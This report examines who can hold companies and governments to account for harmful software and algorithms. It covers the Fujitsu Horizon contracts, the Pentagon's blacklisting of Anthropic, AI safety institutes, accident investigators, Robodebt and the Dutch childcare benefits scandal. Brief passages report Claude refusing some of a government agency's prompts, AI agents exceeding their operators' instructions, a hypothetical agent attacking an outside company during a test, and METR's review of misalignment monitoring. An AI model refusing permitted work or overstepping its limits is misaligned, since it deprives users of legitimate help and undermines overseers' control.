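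In January 2024, Fujitsu voluntarily promised not to bid for new government work until the public inquiry into the Post Office scandal had reported, though the promise allowed work for existing customers. City AM's *Fujitsu rakes in more public sector work after Post Office scandal* reports that Fujitsu received £453 million from government contracts in the 12 months to April 2025, 1% more than the year before. In June 2025 it won a contract worth £220.3 million. The notice on Find a Tender, the government's procurement website, records only one bid, and Briefly's *Fujitsu tops half a billion in govt contracts post-Horizon* identifies the buyer as the UK tax authority. Fujitsu told MPs in January 2026 that it had declined to bid for 49 government tenders and that its contract extensions complied with procurement law, according to Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Director of Fujitsu relating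 to government contract extensions* (2026).

Excluding Fujitsu would have been legally difficult. It was not a party to the Bates case, and no court had convicted it of anything. Before 2025 each public body had to decide for itself whether to exclude a bidder. Under the new Act, public bodies generally disregard events more than five years old, and by 2025 most of the conduct at issue was older than that.

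The Post Office also could not easily replace the software, and a right to terminate is of little use to a customer with no alternative. A second notice on Find a Tender extends Fujitsu's Horizon contract by 12 months, to 31 March 2027, and an earlier extension was worth £63 million. The Post Office will still be paying Fujitsu for a version of the same system more than seven years after the judgment.

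### The supply-chain-risk dispute

In 2026 the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, used a much faster power against Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Two federal laws let the government shut a supplier out of sensitive systems as a "supply chain risk". One of them, section 3252 of the defence code, defines this as the risk that an adversary may sabotage or subvert a national security system. The section does not require the advance notice and hearing that normally come with suspension or debarment. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) suggests that Congress left out these steps because most hostile suppliers would be foreign.

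The dispute began over contract terms in autumn 2025, when the department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. When it refused, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company, and the department then formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk.

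Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two laws, and the courts disagreed. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down the section 3252 designation, the wider ban on contractors and several agencies' orders carrying out Trump's directive. She held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, and that Hegseth had no power to make contractors cut all ties with it. The department remained free to choose another vendor.

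On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the parallel designation by two votes to one. The majority found it reasonable to worry that an overly constrained model might shut down during a military operation, and it rejected the retaliation claim (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear it, because in three major cases since 2018 the court has reversed panels that sided with the executive.

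Neither court was dealing with an AI incident. The closest thing in Lin's account came in 2025, when the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude and it refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem, and Lin found no sign that the agency was dissatisfied. The department also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation, but it identified nothing the company had done to stop that use.

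The appeals court's majority had a fair point that a military should not have to wait for a model to fail in combat before acting, since a power to exclude risky suppliers is meant to work in advance. But the failure the majority feared was hard to reconcile with the evidence in the California case. Anthropic cannot alter or shut down a model once the department has deployed it, and the department tests each new version first. The government's lawyers there argued instead that a future update might contain sabotage. The day after the designation, a senior official emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

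The two courts disagreed about the government's motive, but in both accounts the designation followed Anthropic's refusal to change its terms. Purchasing power therefore served as leverage in a negotiation, whatever other purposes it had. Anthropic was also treated far more severely than Fujitsu, which kept its public contracts after the Horizon judgment. Anthropic gave evidence that the full set of measures would cut its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. According to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, Anthropic argues in its petition for rehearing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. A vendor exposed to such punishment may also become less willing to tell the government what its model cannot safely do.

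### What a buyer learns, and whom it must tell

How much a buyer learns about a failure depends on the kind of failure and on who runs the system. Delta knew at once, because its computers crashed. The Australian department had its faulty report for seven weeks and learned of the errors from a journalist. When a vendor runs a chatbot on its own servers, it usually holds the fullest logs, and the customer may see only complaints. In Claude's military deployment, by contrast, Anthropic cannot see the military customer's prompts or the risk scores that the system records for them. If Claude misread an intelligence report, the customer and its contractors might be the only ones able to know.

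Private buyers usually have no duty to tell anyone that a product failed, unless the failure exposed personal data or a rule for their industry applies. Many have reasons to stay quiet, including confidentiality clauses and the embarrassment of having bought the product. Article 26 of the EU AI Act will require a deployer that identifies a serious incident with a high-risk system to immediately inform the provider and then the authorities. The EU has postponed that duty along with the provider's own reporting duty.

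Public buyers must disclose somewhat more. Under section 71 of the Procurement Act 2023, a British public body must normally publish a notice within 30 days if a supplier's breach leads to termination, damages or a settlement. The same applies if a supplier performs badly and does not improve when given a proper chance. This rule does not cover the Horizon contract because the Post Office signed it under older law. US federal officials record contractors' performance in a database that other agencies consult when they choose suppliers, but the public cannot read it. Federal contractors must report credible evidence of certain frauds and other crimes connected with their contracts, but this duty does not cover software that does not work.

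## Can standards bodies, safety institutes and investigators compel anything?

Accident investigators can compel evidence if a statute gives them that power, but standards bodies, AI safety institutes and private evaluators mostly rely on companies' consent. None of these bodies can fine a company or order it to withdraw a product. They publish findings or recommendations for someone with stronger powers to act on.

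### Standards bodies

A standards body publishes technical documents that describe an agreed way of doing something, such as testing a product or managing a risk. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Department of Commerce, published its AI Risk Management Framework in 2023 to help organisations find, measure and reduce the risks of their AI systems. Organisations choose whether to follow it, and NIST does not check the ones that say they do. In February 2026 NIST began work on the security of AI agents and their ability to work together (Digital Policy Alert, *AI Agent Standards Initiative*, 2026).

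If an AI agent breaks into a computer, NIST cannot demand the logs. Its documents have legal effect only through contracts, courts or legislation. A hospital can write NIST's AI risk management framework into its contract with a software vendor, and a claimant's lawyer can cite it as evidence of what a careful company would have done. A Texas law in force since January 2026 gives a company a defence if it finds its own violation through an internal review and otherwise substantially follows NIST's guidance on generative AI.

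To be certified under ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard from two international standards organisations in Geneva, a company hires an auditor to check how it manages AI, including who is responsible for risks and what records it keeps. The certificate normally lasts three years, with yearly checks, and the auditor can withdraw it. A company that loses its certificate may lose customers, but it can keep selling its product. The auditor does not certify that any particular model is safe. Anthropic obtained a certificate in January 2025, and in summer 2026 it was one of the developers that reported agents acting beyond what their operators intended. This is consistent with holding a certificate, because the standard requires a process for dealing with such events and cannot guarantee that none will happen.

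European harmonised standards have more legal force. The European Commission asks the European standards bodies to write them, and once it publishes a reference to a standard in the EU's *Official Journal*, a product that meets the standard gets a "presumption of conformity". Authorities must then assume the product meets the legal requirements that the standard covers, unless they have evidence that it does not. If a national authority suspects bias in a recruitment program that follows a harmonised standard on training data, it can still investigate and act, but it starts from the assumption that the data complied with the law.

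For some biometric systems, such as certain face-recognition products, Article 43 of the AI Act lets a provider assess its own system before sale if it applies the harmonised standards in full. Otherwise, it must pay an independent body to do the assessment. A committee of technical experts, many of them from industry, can therefore write a standard that removes an outside check. The Commission can refuse to publish a standard's reference, and it can write its own specifications if the standards are late or inadequate.

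ISO/IEC 42001 does not give this presumption. The European bodies have been writing a separate quality-management standard for the AI Act, partly because the international one focuses on an organisation's own risks, while the Act is concerned with risks to the public. They missed their original deadline of April 2025, and the delay was one of the main reasons the EU postponed its rules on high-risk systems.

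### Government safety institutes

The US government's AI testing office has had three names in three years. The Biden administration founded it within NIST as the AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. It became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence in autumn 2026, after a presidential order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026).

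The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has a new name, but its legal position has changed little. No statute sets out its duties. The US Department of Commerce describes its job as helping industry write voluntary standards, making voluntary agreements with developers and running unclassified tests of AI models. It signed such agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Frontier AI National Security Testing Agreements* (2026). NIST had earlier made agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. A company can refuse to have its unreleased model tested. Nobody in the federal government or at the AI companies "is legally obliged to listen to them", according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

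The centre cannot count on being allowed to publish its assessments of models. The administration stopped it from releasing them in June 2026, and by August members of Congress were asking why. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) describes how the centre's officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. This worries critics who think its findings could be softened to suit the industry, while others hope that being closer to the president will bring it more money. The centre has also lacked steady leadership. The White House removed one director after four days in April, and his successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that NIST's director then took over as acting head.

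The Department of Commerce has the power to block an AI model, but it does not use that power through the centre. In 2026 it used export controls to block two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. Transformer reports that the centre seems to have tested the technology days before the models went offline, but that its evaluations had little influence on the decision, which came out of a struggle among presidential advisers.

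President Trump's Executive Order 14409, of 2 June 2026, created a further route for testing, which is voluntary. Developers can ask the government whether a model's hacking abilities make it a "covered frontier model", and the director of the National Security Agency decides. They can then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release the model to other trusted partners. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), rules out using this section to create a compulsory licence or approval for new models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part or if 30 days is too short to find the risks.

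In September the president published an AI safety accord, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #83*. It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, and it too is voluntary. ABC News notes that the administration has not said how it will monitor the companies.

The US House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), a bill before Congress, would give the centre a statutory basis but expressly deny its director regulatory, rulemaking or enforcement authority. The director may publish evaluations but need not. Information that a developer supplies to the centre may not be made public without the developer's consent, and no federal, state or local government may use it to regulate the related activity. If a developer gave the centre a log showing that its agent had attacked an outside company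 during a test, a state regulator that wanted to act on the attack would probably have to get the facts some other way.

The House science committee approved the bill unanimously in June, with $20 million a year for the centre. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that amount insufficient and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, then withdrew it, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill does not appear to have become law. If enacted, it would expire after five years.

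The UK's AI Security Institute also lacks regulatory powers, but it has more influence. It has roughly six to eight times the US centre's funding, depending on whether a federal loan to the US centre is counted, and more than three times its staff. Transformer reports that when OpenAI released GPT-5.6 and Anthropic released Mythos and Fable, the companies' own documents listed several vulnerabilities found by the UK institute and none found by the US centre. The institute's chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI. Its findings can therefore reach ministers and regulators quickly, although companies break no law by ignoring them.

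In a statement to Parliament on 7 September 2026, the AI minister listed the institute itself, along with OpenAI and Anthropic, among the organisations whose agents had exceeded their instructions over the summer (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial intelligence update*).

Britain may soon have compulsory powers. *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that in October the government announced changes to legislation and a new incident response. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reports that the government then proposed a clause in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would give it very broad discretion to inspect AI companies and test their systems, wherever in the world they are. The government would hold these powers, but would presumably need the institute's staff to do the testing.

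### Accident investigators

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency that investigates transport accidents, has a much firmer legal basis. Its investigators can enter an accident site, examine a vehicle, copy records and subpoena witnesses, and a federal court can enforce the subpoenas. The board also invites companies to join an investigation as "parties", which contribute engineers and data but may not send lawyers or insurers to represent them.

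On 18 March 2018, a Volvo test car running Uber's self-driving software killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was behind the wheel. Because the NTSB had the car's data, it could reconstruct the crash to a fraction of a second. The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else. Each time, it discarded its record of her movement, so it could not predict her path. Uber's engineers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

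The software detected an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact. It then held off braking for one second, because Uber had added a delay to stop the car from braking for false alarms. Uber had also disabled Volvo's own emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving.

In November 2019 the board found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It also blamed Uber's poor safety culture and Arizona's weak oversight of testing, among other factors. The board made six recommendations. It asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car-safety regulator, to require companies to submit safety plans before testing on public roads, and to assess those plans. It also asked Arizona to vet applications for tests, and Uber to finish setting up a safety management system. The law requires the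 Secretary of Transportation, whose department includes NHTSA, to reply within 90 days, but Arizona and Uber had no such duty.

Other officials had the power to stop the tests or punish anyone for the crash. Arizona's governor suspended Uber's testing eight days after it. In March 2019, a county prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against the company. Vasquez, the only person charged, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' supervised probation. NHTSA could have ordered a recall if it had found a safety defect.

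The Cyber Safety Review Board resembled the NTSB but had much less legal backing. President Biden ordered its creation in 2021, and the Department of Homeland Security appointed officials and private-sector experts to study major cyberattacks. It could not subpoena anyone. In 2024 it reported on how hackers with ties to China broke into email that Microsoft hosted for 22 organisations, including the US State and Commerce departments. The board concluded that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion and that its security culture needed an overhaul.

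Microsoft cooperated, and the board's questions had some effect before the report came out. In September 2023 the company had said publicly that the hackers probably got the key from a file saved after a software crash. It later found no evidence of this, but corrected its statement only in March 2024, after the board had asked about it repeatedly. That June its president, Brad Smith, told Congress that Microsoft accepted responsibility for every problem in the report, though the board could not require it to fix any of them.

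On 20 January 2025, the day President Trump took office, the Department of Homeland Security ended the membership of all its advisory committees, including the Cyber Safety Review Board. The board was investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese-linked intrusion into American telephone companies, and never published a report on it. Since Congress had not created the board, the department did not need Congress to close it. A statute makes an investigator harder to abolish but does not fully protect its independence. Congress established the NTSB by statute, yet Trump removed its vice-chairman in May 2025.

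### Evaluators inside AI companies

The newest investigators work for private organisations and depend on the companies they study for access. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six staff of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) compares them to the examiners US bank regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited publishing rights.

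In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

The comparison with bank examiners is only partly right. The law entitles a bank examiner to the bank's records, and the examiner's agency can fine the bank or order it to change its conduct. METR's staff have the access Anthropic agreed to give them. If a company ended such an arrangement, the evaluators could at most try to enforce the contract, and no regulator would be obliged to step in. The companies also choose their evaluators. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that safety claims about AI rely entirely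 on companies' own evaluations or on assessors the companies select.

Even so, an outsider with private access can learn things that the public cannot. On 20 October METR published a review of Anthropic's claim that, as of July, there was a low risk of its models causing catastrophic harm through misalignment (pursuing aims their developer did not intend). METR's best guess was that the claim was correct, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm. It called Anthropic's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. Readers of the review cannot check METR's judgement against those examples.

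### Do investigators learn more because they cannot punish?

The argument for giving HSSIB, the English health investigator, no power to impose penalties was that people talk more freely to someone who cannot punish them. The Microsoft case gives this some support, since the company answered a board that could not force it to.

The Uber case is less encouraging. Vasquez told NTSB investigators that she had been watching the self-driving system's display and had not used her phones until after the crash. Police then obtained Hulu records showing that her account had been streaming a television programme until about the time of the crash. Her lawyers later said that she had only been listening to it. The NTSB could not punish Vasquez or protect her from prosecution. Federal law keeps the board's reports out of lawsuits for damages, but this does little for a witness who fears a criminal charge.

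People's willingness to talk therefore depends on what everyone else can do with their answers, as well as on the investigator's own powers. HSSIB can promise witnesses more confidentiality than the NTSB can, because the law protects its evidence from disclosure. Both bodies can compel people to provide evidence, even though neither can punish them. Homeland Security officials evidently thought that goodwill was not enough. In 2023 they asked Congress to give the Cyber Safety Review Board subpoena power, but Congress did not. The NTSB's weakness is that it cannot protect evidence as well as HSSIB can, whereas the House bill on the AI testing centre would restrict how regulators use what companies disclose but would not oblige companies to disclose anything.

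An investigation also achieves little if nobody acts on its findings. After a driver using Tesla's Autopilot died in Florida in 2016, the NTSB asked six carmakers to prevent people from using such systems in conditions they were not designed for. Five replied, but in February 2020 the board's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, said Tesla had not answered in 881 days. During that time, two more drivers had died with Autopilot engaged in crashes that the board investigated, and Sumwalt could do little except criticize Tesla publicly. In December 2023, after a long NHTSA investigation, Tesla recalled about two million cars to strengthen Autopilot's checks on drivers.

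The board's advice on self-driving tests had mixed results. NHTSA did not make companies submit safety plans, and in 2020 it set up a voluntary scheme for sharing information about tests. But in 2021 it ordered companies to report crashes involving automated driving.

The NTSB reports that recipients have adopted more than 80% of its recommendations. Its record is strongest in aviation, where it can address recommendations to the Federal Aviation Administration, a regulator with the power to ground aircraft. An AI incident board modeled on the NTSB would need a regulator with similar power to receive its reports.

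## Who can punish a government for a harmful algorithm?

Hardly anyone can punish a government for a harmful algorithm the way a regulator can punish a company. People can sue it, and in some countries a data protection authority can fine it, but taxpayers cover the cost. Most other watchdogs can only investigate and recommend, and criminal law often does not apply to the state. The two best-documented cases are Australia's Robodebt scheme and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. In both, the practice continued for years after government lawyers warned that officials were acting unlawfully.

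### How Robodebt produced false debts

Robodebt, which began as a pilot in 2015, was a programme for recovering overpaid welfare benefits. It used simple arithmetic, not machine learning. Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight. The Department of Human Services, which paid the benefits, took a person's annual income from tax records, divided it by the number of fortnights and compared the average with what the person had reported. If the average was higher, the department asked for an explanation. If the person did not reply, or the reply did not satisfy the department, it demanded money back and usually added a 10% recovery fee.

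Suppose a student earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, loses her job, and claims benefits for the other half, reporting no income. Her A$13,000 averages A$500 a fortnight over the year. The department's calculation would show A$500 of unreported income in each of the 13 fortnights she spent on benefits, and she would seem to owe money although her reports were accurate.

Officials knew of the problem before the programme started. The department's analysis in 2014 found that just over 95% of the debts calculated by averaging differed from the amounts its staff worked out manually. That year, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, advised that the method might not be consistent with the law. Both facts appear in a summary of the later Royal Commission's findings, released by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet. In March 2015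 a cabinet committee approved a proposal that did not mention averaging and included an assurance that the way the government assessed income would not change.

### Tribunal rulings that changed nothing

People could dispute a debt at the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed government decisions. Between 2016 and 2022, its members made 431 decisions that questioned the legal basis for averaging and about 114 that accepted it in the circumstances of the case, according to *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration* (2024) by Justice Emilios Kyrou, then the tribunal's president.

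The tribunal heard these cases in private and did not publish its decisions. Each decision settled one person's debt and did not bind the department, or even other tribunal members, in later cases. The department never appealed to the second tier, whose decisions the tribunal usually published. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, ruled that averaging could not legally prove a debt. The department's lawyers found no grounds to challenge his ruling, but the department went on averaging and did not tell the tribunal about the ruling in later cases. In May 2018 an internal recommendation against appealing another decision gave as one reason that an appeal would put the method "squarely into the public arena".

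A new tribunal replaced the old one in October 2024. It must publish decisions that involve significant conclusions of law, and it can compel a department to attend a hearing. Its president must tell ministers about systemic problems and can send an important case to a senior panel, whose rulings other members must take into account. Kyrou believes that under these rules the tribunal would have confronted Robodebt by March 2017, but he concedes that the department could have avoided a panel ruling.

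### The Ombudsman's reports

The Commonwealth Ombudsman investigates complaints against federal agencies. It can obtain documents, publish reports and make recommendations, but cannot order an agency to stop what it is doing. Manthorpe (2019), then the Ombudsman, told Parliament in *Inquiry into Centrelink’s compliance program* that the office had monitored Robodebt since July 2016. It opened a formal investigation in January 2017.

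Officials at the Department of Social Services misled the Ombudsman's investigators. At a meeting on 16 January they did not mention the 2014 legal advice. They then obtained new advice that supported averaging, and when the Ombudsman's office asked for the department's legal advice in February, they held back the 2014 advice. They sent both on 1 March and falsely claimed that the programme had changed to meet the earlier objections.

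The acting Ombudsman, Richard Glenn, published his report in April 2017. He criticised the scheme's usability, transparency, planning and testing (Commonwealth Ombudsman, *Ombudsman publishes report on Centrelink’s automated debt system*, 2017). His staff had drafted a passage on whether the scheme was legal, but it was left out of the published report. Ministers and officials then cited the report for years as evidence that the scheme was lawful. The Royal Commission later concluded that the investigation "did more harm than good", according to The Canberra Times.

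The deception explains only part of this failure. Glenn had the 2014 advice more than a month before he published his report, and he could have tried to get the legal question before the tribunal. A second report, in April 2019, made four more recommendations, but averaging continued for another seven months.

### The Federal Court case

Robodebt stopped after individual debtors sued in the Federal Court, where the government would have had to publicly defend using averaged tax data to establish debts. The government avoided a decision in the first case by cancelling the debt of the claimant, Madeleine Masterton. Deanna Amato brought the second case. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers, advised that aspects of averaging did not comply with social security law. The government abandoned the method on 19 November, and on 27 November the court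 made orders, agreed by both sides, declaring that averaged tax data could not establish that Amato owed a debt.

The orders dealt with one woman's debt, and the judge had not heard a full argument. But a public declaration by a federal court would have helped anyone else who sued over the same calculation, whereas the 431 unpublished decisions could not. In May 2020 the government estimated that it would repay A$721 million to about 373,000 people (Carney, 2020).

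### The Royal Commission and its referrals

After a change of government, Australia set up a Royal Commission in August 2022, a temporary public inquiry with strong powers to obtain evidence. Catherine Holmes, a retired chief justice of Queensland, led the inquiry. It issued 380 compulsory notices for information and documents, received more than 958,000 documents from the government, and heard 115 witnesses. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) contains 57 recommendations, including that departments have a legal duty to assist the Ombudsman.

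Holmes could not fine, dismiss or convict anyone. She put her allegations against individuals in a sealed chapter, so as not to prejudice future trials, and referred them to bodies that might act on them. None of these referrals led to a prosecution:

- The Australian Federal Police investigated whether a witness had lied to the Royal Commission. They closed the case because they lacked enough admissible evidence that the witness had intended to mislead it, according to the AFP's *Update on Robodebt allegations*.
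- The Public Service Commission found in September 2024 that two former heads of the Department of Human Services, Kathryn Campbell and Renée Leon, had repeatedly breached the public service code of conduct. Both had already left the public service, so it could not demote or dismiss them.
- The National Anti-Corruption Commission, which investigates serious corruption in the federal public sector, received referrals about six people, including Campbell and Scott Morrison, who was the minister for social services in 2015 and later prime minister.

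The anti-corruption commission decided in April 2024 to take no action. After complaints from the public, its independent inspector found that the commissioner had mishandled a conflict of interest over one of the six referrals, and recommended that someone else reconsider the decision. Geoffrey Nettle, a retired High Court judge, reconsidered it and decided that the commission should investigate all six. A deputy commissioner then held private hearings over 35 days.

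The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford*, published on 11 March 2026, found that two former officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. It found that Mark Withnell intentionally misled the Department of Social Services while officials prepared the 2015 cabinet proposal, and that Serena Wilson intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. It cleared the other four, including Morrison and Campbell.

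The commission did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors, because the admissible evidence was not strong enough to prove a crime beyond reasonable doubt. Some of the most important admissions were inadmissible. Witnesses cannot refuse to answer the commission's questions on the ground that the answers might incriminate them, and in return those answers generally cannot be used against them in a criminal trial. This helps an inquiry find out what happened, but it can make a conviction harder. A police investigation in 2017, in which witnesses could have stayed silent, might have produced less information but more evidence that a court could use.

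The government published the sealed chapter the next day. By then every investigation arising from the Royal Commission had finished, according to Canberra Daily's *Revealed* (2026). Felicity de Somerville, whose bank account the scheme emptied of A$11,500 in 2017, told reporters the lack of consequences was "grossly disappointing but not surprising".

### The Robodebt settlements

The heaviest financial consequence for the government came through a class action. Before the Royal Commission was set up, the government agreed to a first settlement that gave claimants about A$112 million on top of their refunds. The commission's evidence then showed how much officials had known. The claimants' lawyers appealed against the first settlement in September 2024, and a year later the government agreed to pay another A$475 million (Robbie, 2025, *'Largest class action settlement in Australian history'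 poised for approval*).

Justice Jonathan Beach approved the new settlement on 23 June 2026. About 125,000 of the estimated 450,000 people the scheme affected had registered, according to The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026). The settlement averages A$3,800 for each registered claimant. People who chose a fixed payment should receive it between October 2026 and March 2027, but those who asked for an individual assessment will wait until at least mid-2028, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*.

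The Royal Commission could not award damages, but without its evidence the claimants would probably have had little chance of a second settlement more than four times the size of the first. The New Daily puts the total cost of Robodebt to the government at more than A$2.4 billion, although officials had told Morrison in 2015 that it would save about A$1 billion.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

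The Dutch scandal involved a machine-learning system, although much of the harm came from the rules around it. Parents in the Netherlands can claim a childcare allowance, which a division of the tax administration pays in advance. From 2013 the division used a risk classification model to decide which applications its staff should check. Officials had trained the model on past applications that staff had judged correct or incorrect, and it gave each new one a risk score. One input was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen, and not being one could raise the score. The administration removed this input in October 2018.

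A high score led a member of staff to review the file, but was not itself a finding of fraud. The reviewer could stop the payments in the meantime. Parents then had to prove their costs, and under the rule that the administration applied, they could lose the whole year's allowance over a missing document or a small unpaid contribution. Many had to repay tens of thousands of euros, and some lost their homes or jobs. Early estimates were that about 26,000 parents were wrongly accused of fraud between 2005 and 2019.

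In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser in the administration, wrote in a memo that it had acted wrongly towards a group of parents who used the same childminding agency and should compensate them. Her managers did not follow the advice, and the memo became public only in late 2020. The National Ombudsman, who cannot impose a remedy, investigated the same group's case and also recommended compensation in August 2017. The parents began to receive it in December 2019.

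Dutch courts could have helped sooner, but the Council of State, the highest court for most disputes with the government, wrongly accepted for years that the law required full repayment. Lower courts generally followed its published rulings. The Council reversed its position in October 2019 and ruled that the administration could take individual circumstances into account. The failure in Australia was different, because many tribunal members reached the right answer but their decisions were not published.

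### The fines on the tax administration

The Dutch Data Protection Authority has power over government bodies as well as companies. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets each member state decide whether public authorities can be fined. The Netherlands chose to allow it, while Germany largely did not.

In December 2021 the authority fined the finance minister, who is legally responsible for the tax administration's data, €2.75 million. It found that the administration's processing of nationality data was unlawful and discriminatory, contrary to the GDPR's requirements of lawfulness and fairness. The administration needed to know whether applicants were legally entitled to the allowance, but it used their nationality to predict errors and to look for organised fraud, although it did not need nationality for either purpose. It had also kept records of about 1.4 million people's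 second nationality, which it should have deleted in 2014.

In April 2022 the authority fined the administration a further €3.7 million over a separate blacklist of suspected fraudsters, which contained more than 270,000 people. It found six breaches of the GDPR, including the lack of any legal basis for the list, inaccurate entries and poor security. The administration had stopped using the list in 2020.

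The €6.45 million in fines went to the national treasury, so the money moved from one part of the state to another. None of it came from individual officials or went to parents. The British information commissioner has mostly avoided fining public bodies since 2022, partly because fines can reduce the money available for the people those bodies serve.

Fining a government has some value. To fine the ministry, the Data Protection Authority had to set out which laws it had broken in a decision that the ministry could challenge in court, and a minister can't dismiss that as easily as an ombudsman's recommendation. A fine can also hurt a small agency or town council that has to cover it from its own budget, but it deters a finance ministry much less. An order to stop using the data would have protected more people if it had come in 2016, but the administration had already ended the practices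 by the time of the fines.

### Why prosecutors did not charge the state

In May 2020 the Dutch finance ministry reported its own tax administration to prosecutors for possible discrimination and possible extortion, in the form of officials knowingly demanding money that people did not owe. On 7 January 2021 the prosecutors announced that they would not open a criminal investigation. They saw too little indication that individual officials had committed these offences, and the tax administration was immune from prosecution because it is part of the state.

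The Dutch state's immunity from prosecution comes mainly from a 1994 Supreme Court decision about pollution at the Volkel military air base. The court reasoned that the state acts in the general interest and that ministers answer to parliament for its actions. In 2015 the Dutch Senate rejected a bill to abolish the immunity. Ministers can be prosecuted personally, but only the government or the House of Representatives can start a prosecution for offences they commit in office. A minister's political allies may therefore decide whether the minister stands trial.

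Other countries have made exceptions. Since 2008, British prosecutors have been able to charge government departments with corporate manslaughter, although the offence does not cover public policy decisions, such as how to allocate scarce money. A department could perhaps be charged for negligently running a triage model that caused deaths. A department that demanded payment of false debts, and some of whose targets later took their own lives, could be charged only if prosecutors could prove that a gross breach of a duty of care had caused the deaths.

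### The Dutch government's resignation

A committee of the House of Representatives questioned ministers and officials under oath in November 2020. Its December report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, concluded that the authorities had violated basic principles of the rule of law. The committee blamed parliament and the courts as well as the government. Prime Minister Mark Rutte's whole cabinet resigned on 15 January 2021 but stayed on as a caretaker government. Rutte's party again won the most seats in the March election, and he formed a new government in January 2022.

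Just before Christmas 2020 the government had promised at least €30,000 to each parent it recognised as a victim. By early 2025 officials had recognised more than 40,000 of the nearly 70,000 applicants. The expected cost of the recovery operation had passed €10 billion, and many parents were still waiting for an assessment of losses above the flat sum. The two fines would have paid for 215 of the €30,000 payments. Palmen, the lawyer whose advice her managers had ignored, has been the minister in charge of redress since December 2024, apart from two weeks in 2025.

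### Is political accountability the right sanction?

Many lawyers and politicians argue that parliament and voters, not criminal courts, should hold a government accountable for a failed programme. Elected politicians usually chose the programme, so judges who punished the state for it would be judging a political decision. The public, including the victims, would pay any fine, while a resignation or lost election affects the people responsible.

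This argument depends on parliament and voters finding out what happened while the people responsible are still in office. In Australia, officials hid the legal problem from the cabinet and misled the Ombudsman. The Royal Commission suggested a body to monitor and audit automated government decisions, which would help because someone other than the department could check the calculations.

Political accountability also depends on ministers accepting responsibility for their departments. AAP reported that Morrison welcomed the anti-corruption commission's findings, saying ministers must be able to rely on the advice they receive. He has a point, since no minister can check every legal opinion. But voters cannot remove officials, and the two officials the commission found corrupt will not face a criminal court. If relying on officials fully excuses a minister, political accountability applies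 to neither the minister nor the officials.

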